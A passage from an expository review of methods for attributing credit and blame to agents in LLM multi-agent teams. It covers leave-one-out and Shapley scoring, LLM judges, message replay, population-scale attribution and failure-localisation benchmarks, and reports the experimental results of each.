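The score also depends on which model is the substitute. In another experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did almost nothing useful in the roles it took over, so replacement had much the same effect as removal. A replacement score is best read as the value of one model over another in a particular role.

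Neither score shows which agent would benefit most from a better prompt. In the programming teams, only the coder could edit the solution. Removing it gave scores of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two layouts without an orchestrator, but improving its prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03. Lu and colleagues improved one agent's prompt per team and compared ways of choosing that agent. The average success rate was 44.2% when they chose it by its removal score. When they chose it by the measured effect of a new prompt, the rate was 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values.

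### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Running every combination of agents on PlanCraft cost about 264 US dollars per layout. Asking a language model to judge how each reduced team would have done cost about 7 dollars. But its judgements differed from the results of actually removing agents in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and asking the judge to critique and revise its answer didn't reliably help.

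The judges were better at ranking teams than at predicting their success rates. In centralised PlanCraft teams, their rankings had correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 with those from real removal. Repeated runs of real removal had correlations of only 0.76 to 0.86 with one another, so the judges had limited room to do better. On research questions with independent workers, however, the correlations were between −0.72 and −0.77. Actual success rates there were uniformly low, so there was little difference to rank, but a user who relied on the judge would have had no warning that its rankings were unreliable.

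### How much leave-one-out saves

For a team of five workers and an orchestrator, leave-one-out needs 7 configurations and exact Shapley values need 63. Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out used 2.2 to 3.3 times fewer tokens when agents were removed, and 5.3 to 11.9 times fewer when their models were replaced, which leaves every agent running. The difference is smaller for removal probably because the small teams that Shapley values also require use few tokens.

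The rankings from leave-one-out and Shapley values had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention. Part of this agreement comes from agents that are obviously essential. With the essential agent kept in every team and only the others ranked, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average. The correlation was also low in some WorkBench layouts, at 0.10 to 0.50. Two workers there had the same role, and leave-one-out gave them both scores near zero, as it does with duplicated facts in a prompt.

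Leave-one-out was nearly as good as Shapley values for choosing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues applied each intervention to the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rates. Leave-one-out scored 0.004 lower than Shapley values on this measure, where a typical value was 0.38. It is therefore a sensible default for teams like these, but finding backup agents also requires removing agents in pairs.

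### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

The third choice, which outcome to measure, can reverse a ranking. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that discusses medical cases, by replacing each agent's GPT-5-mini with a Qwen model. They measured accuracy on 100 diagnostic questions and on 200 questions about medical ethics.

Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08, so the original model had helped with both. Replacing the specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, so the original had helped accuracy but lowered the ethics score. Ranking the agents by their contribution to accuracy gave almost the reverse of ranking them by their contribution to the ethics score.

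Replacing the specialist, the triage agent and the agent that reviews the doctors' reasoning raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The samples are small, so 0.01 on the diagnostic test is one question and 4 points on the ethics test is eight. Even so, replacement and removal had opposite effects, which is a good reason to test the change one plans to make.

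### Scoring the recorded exchange

All these methods run the team many times, but *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* works from the record of a single run. Its method, SLIC, uses a language model to trace each scored point in the final answer back through the messages to the statements it came from. SLIC then finds the smallest sets of agents whose statements were enough to support that point, and uses a Shapley calculation to divide the credit among the agents.

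In the paper's example, agent B supplies a key piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer from B's original. The trace may yield two supporting sets, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. SLIC drops the larger set because B and E are enough, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets none. If another agent, A, had independently supplied the same evidence, E would get two-thirds of the credit and A and B one-sixth each, whereas leave-one-out would give A and B none.

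The paper tested SLIC on 50 medical questions, with three agents that worked separately before the system combined their answers. SLIC's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a model that judged each agent's contribution directly. SLIC used about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. This was a favourable case because the agents couldn't influence one another. One of SLIC's recurring errors was missing cases where either of two agents alone would have been enough, though it should have an advantage over leave-one-out in those cases.

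A second experiment covered four workflows in which agents did build on one another's work. SLIC's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the damage from strong errors injected into each agent's output, and 0.81 with the effect of removing the agent. Some agents were exceptions because they contributed little content but had enough control over the workflow to ruin the result. That control doesn't appear in a record of what was said unless the agent used it.

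### Replaying one message

Scores can also apply to single messages. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, introduce C3, which goes back to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. The later agents keep the same models and settings, but they write new text in response to each alternative. A message's score is the average result after it minus the average after the other alternatives:

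$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

where $n$ is the number of alternatives and each has the same number of continuations. If three plans lead to success in 75%, 50% and 25% of continuations, they score 0.375, 0 and −0.375.

Chen and colleagues prefer this to deleting the message, because deletion makes the next agent respond to an empty input that it would rarely or never receive. The resulting bias shifts all the alternatives at one point equally, so it doesn't affect their order, but it distorts comparisons between agents. Running more continuations doesn't reduce the bias.

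C3 was tested on maths problems with a team of two agents, one that plans and one that solves. With 4 continuations per message, C3's ranking of the alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16. Two rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so using 4 was almost as good as using 16. A model trained to predict the value of a message had a correlation of only 0.29.

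The method worked much less well for the opening message of a long chain. The researchers split the continuations into two halves and ranked the alternatives using each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten. The correlation fell partly because the noise grew somewhat, but mainly because the opening message of the ten-agent chain had very little effect on the result. More continuations would reduce the noise, but the effect may be too small to be worth measuring.

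C3 is unbiased only if the record contains everything the later agents use, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. If an agent has already sent an email or changed a website, restoring the text doesn't undo the action.

### Populations of a million agents

Removing each agent in turn and rerunning the simulation is impractical with a million agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the Aumann–Shapley value, which is the same calculation as integrated gradients, with agents as the features. For the formulas in the paper, the calculation takes less than ten milliseconds for a million agents.

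The paper applied the method to two weeks of public activity by 1,671,587 users of Bluesky, a social network. One outcome was how heated a topic was, computed from users' followers, posts and replies. For a technology topic, the 10% of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of the total. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, the same method put that group's share at 48%. Part of this shift comes from choosing visible users, but random samples of 100 didn't reproduce the result for all users either.

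The paper proves that a single scaling factor is guaranteed to correct a small sample only when the outcome is linear. Variance, a common measure of polarisation, shows why. With a baseline of zero, a user whose activity is $x$, in a sample of $n$ users with mean $\bar{x}$, gets a score of

$$\phi = \frac{x\,(x - \bar{x})}{n}$$

A user with an activity of 4 has a positive score if the average is 2 and a negative score if the average is 5. Multiplying the scores by a positive factor can't change their signs.

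The method needs a smooth formula linking the agents' features to the outcome, and it divides up the value of that formula. It doesn't estimate what would have happened if a user had stayed silent, because that silence might have led others to post less. The paper states that its scores are not causal claims of that kind.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

The agent that contributes most to a team may not be the one that causes a particular failure. In a programming team, the coder contributes most, but a failure may come from a planner that misread the problem. Shapley values are also awkward for a failed run. If failure counts as zero, the scores must add up to zero, and they may all be zero if every smaller team fails too. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) therefore propose, but have not tested, using Shapley values for successful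 runs and searching for the first error in failed ones. They don't treat every step after that error as wrong, because later agents may be trying to repair the damage.

The usual test of fault-finding is Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people marked the earliest decisive error. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), it contains 126 runs of one agent system and 58 of another. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave such runs to several models in October 2026. The shorter runs had 9 steps on average and the longer ones 29:

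| Model | Right agent, shorter runs | Right step, shorter runs | Right agent, longer runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The best models found the right step in about half of the shorter runs and well over a third of the longer ones, far more often than random guessing would. The percentages are multiples of 1/63 and 1/28, which suggests that the tests used about half of the benchmark. If so, Opus 4.8 found the right step in just one more of the longer runs than Opus 5 did.

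Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a probe found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. They conclude that the models' activations contain information that their answers don't reflect. But the probes were trained on labelled failures, which the prompted models weren't given, so they may have picked up regularities of the benchmark. Training probes on a copy of the model with random weights would help rule this out.

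Some apparent mistakes may also be reasonable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that benchmarks with one correct answer make models look worse than they are. Sometimes no agent is at fault because the task is broken. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that a model able to run code and tests could distinguish agent failures from task defects almost as consistently as people, while weaker models attributed too many failures to the task.

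*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids much of the doubt about labels by creating failures with a known cause. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run, injects one error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the pipeline keeps only errors that turn success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs. The labels are more reliable than a reader's judgement, but injected errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

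Such runs can also serve as training data. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on replayed and fault-injected runs, and the model beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18%.

### Checking a suspected cause by rerunning

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to return the agent to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue.

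An earlier point in a run can be hard to restore exactly, because the saved state may leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed set of actions, without a language model. The five continuations always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it as well removed every difference.

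An investigator would have missed the problem by comparing the copies only with one another, or by checking only the final grade, which never changed. An investigator therefore needs to compare an unedited restored run with the original before trusting any edited run. Exact replay may be impossible for models accessed through a company's interface, even with identical settings. In that case, the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare how often each fails.
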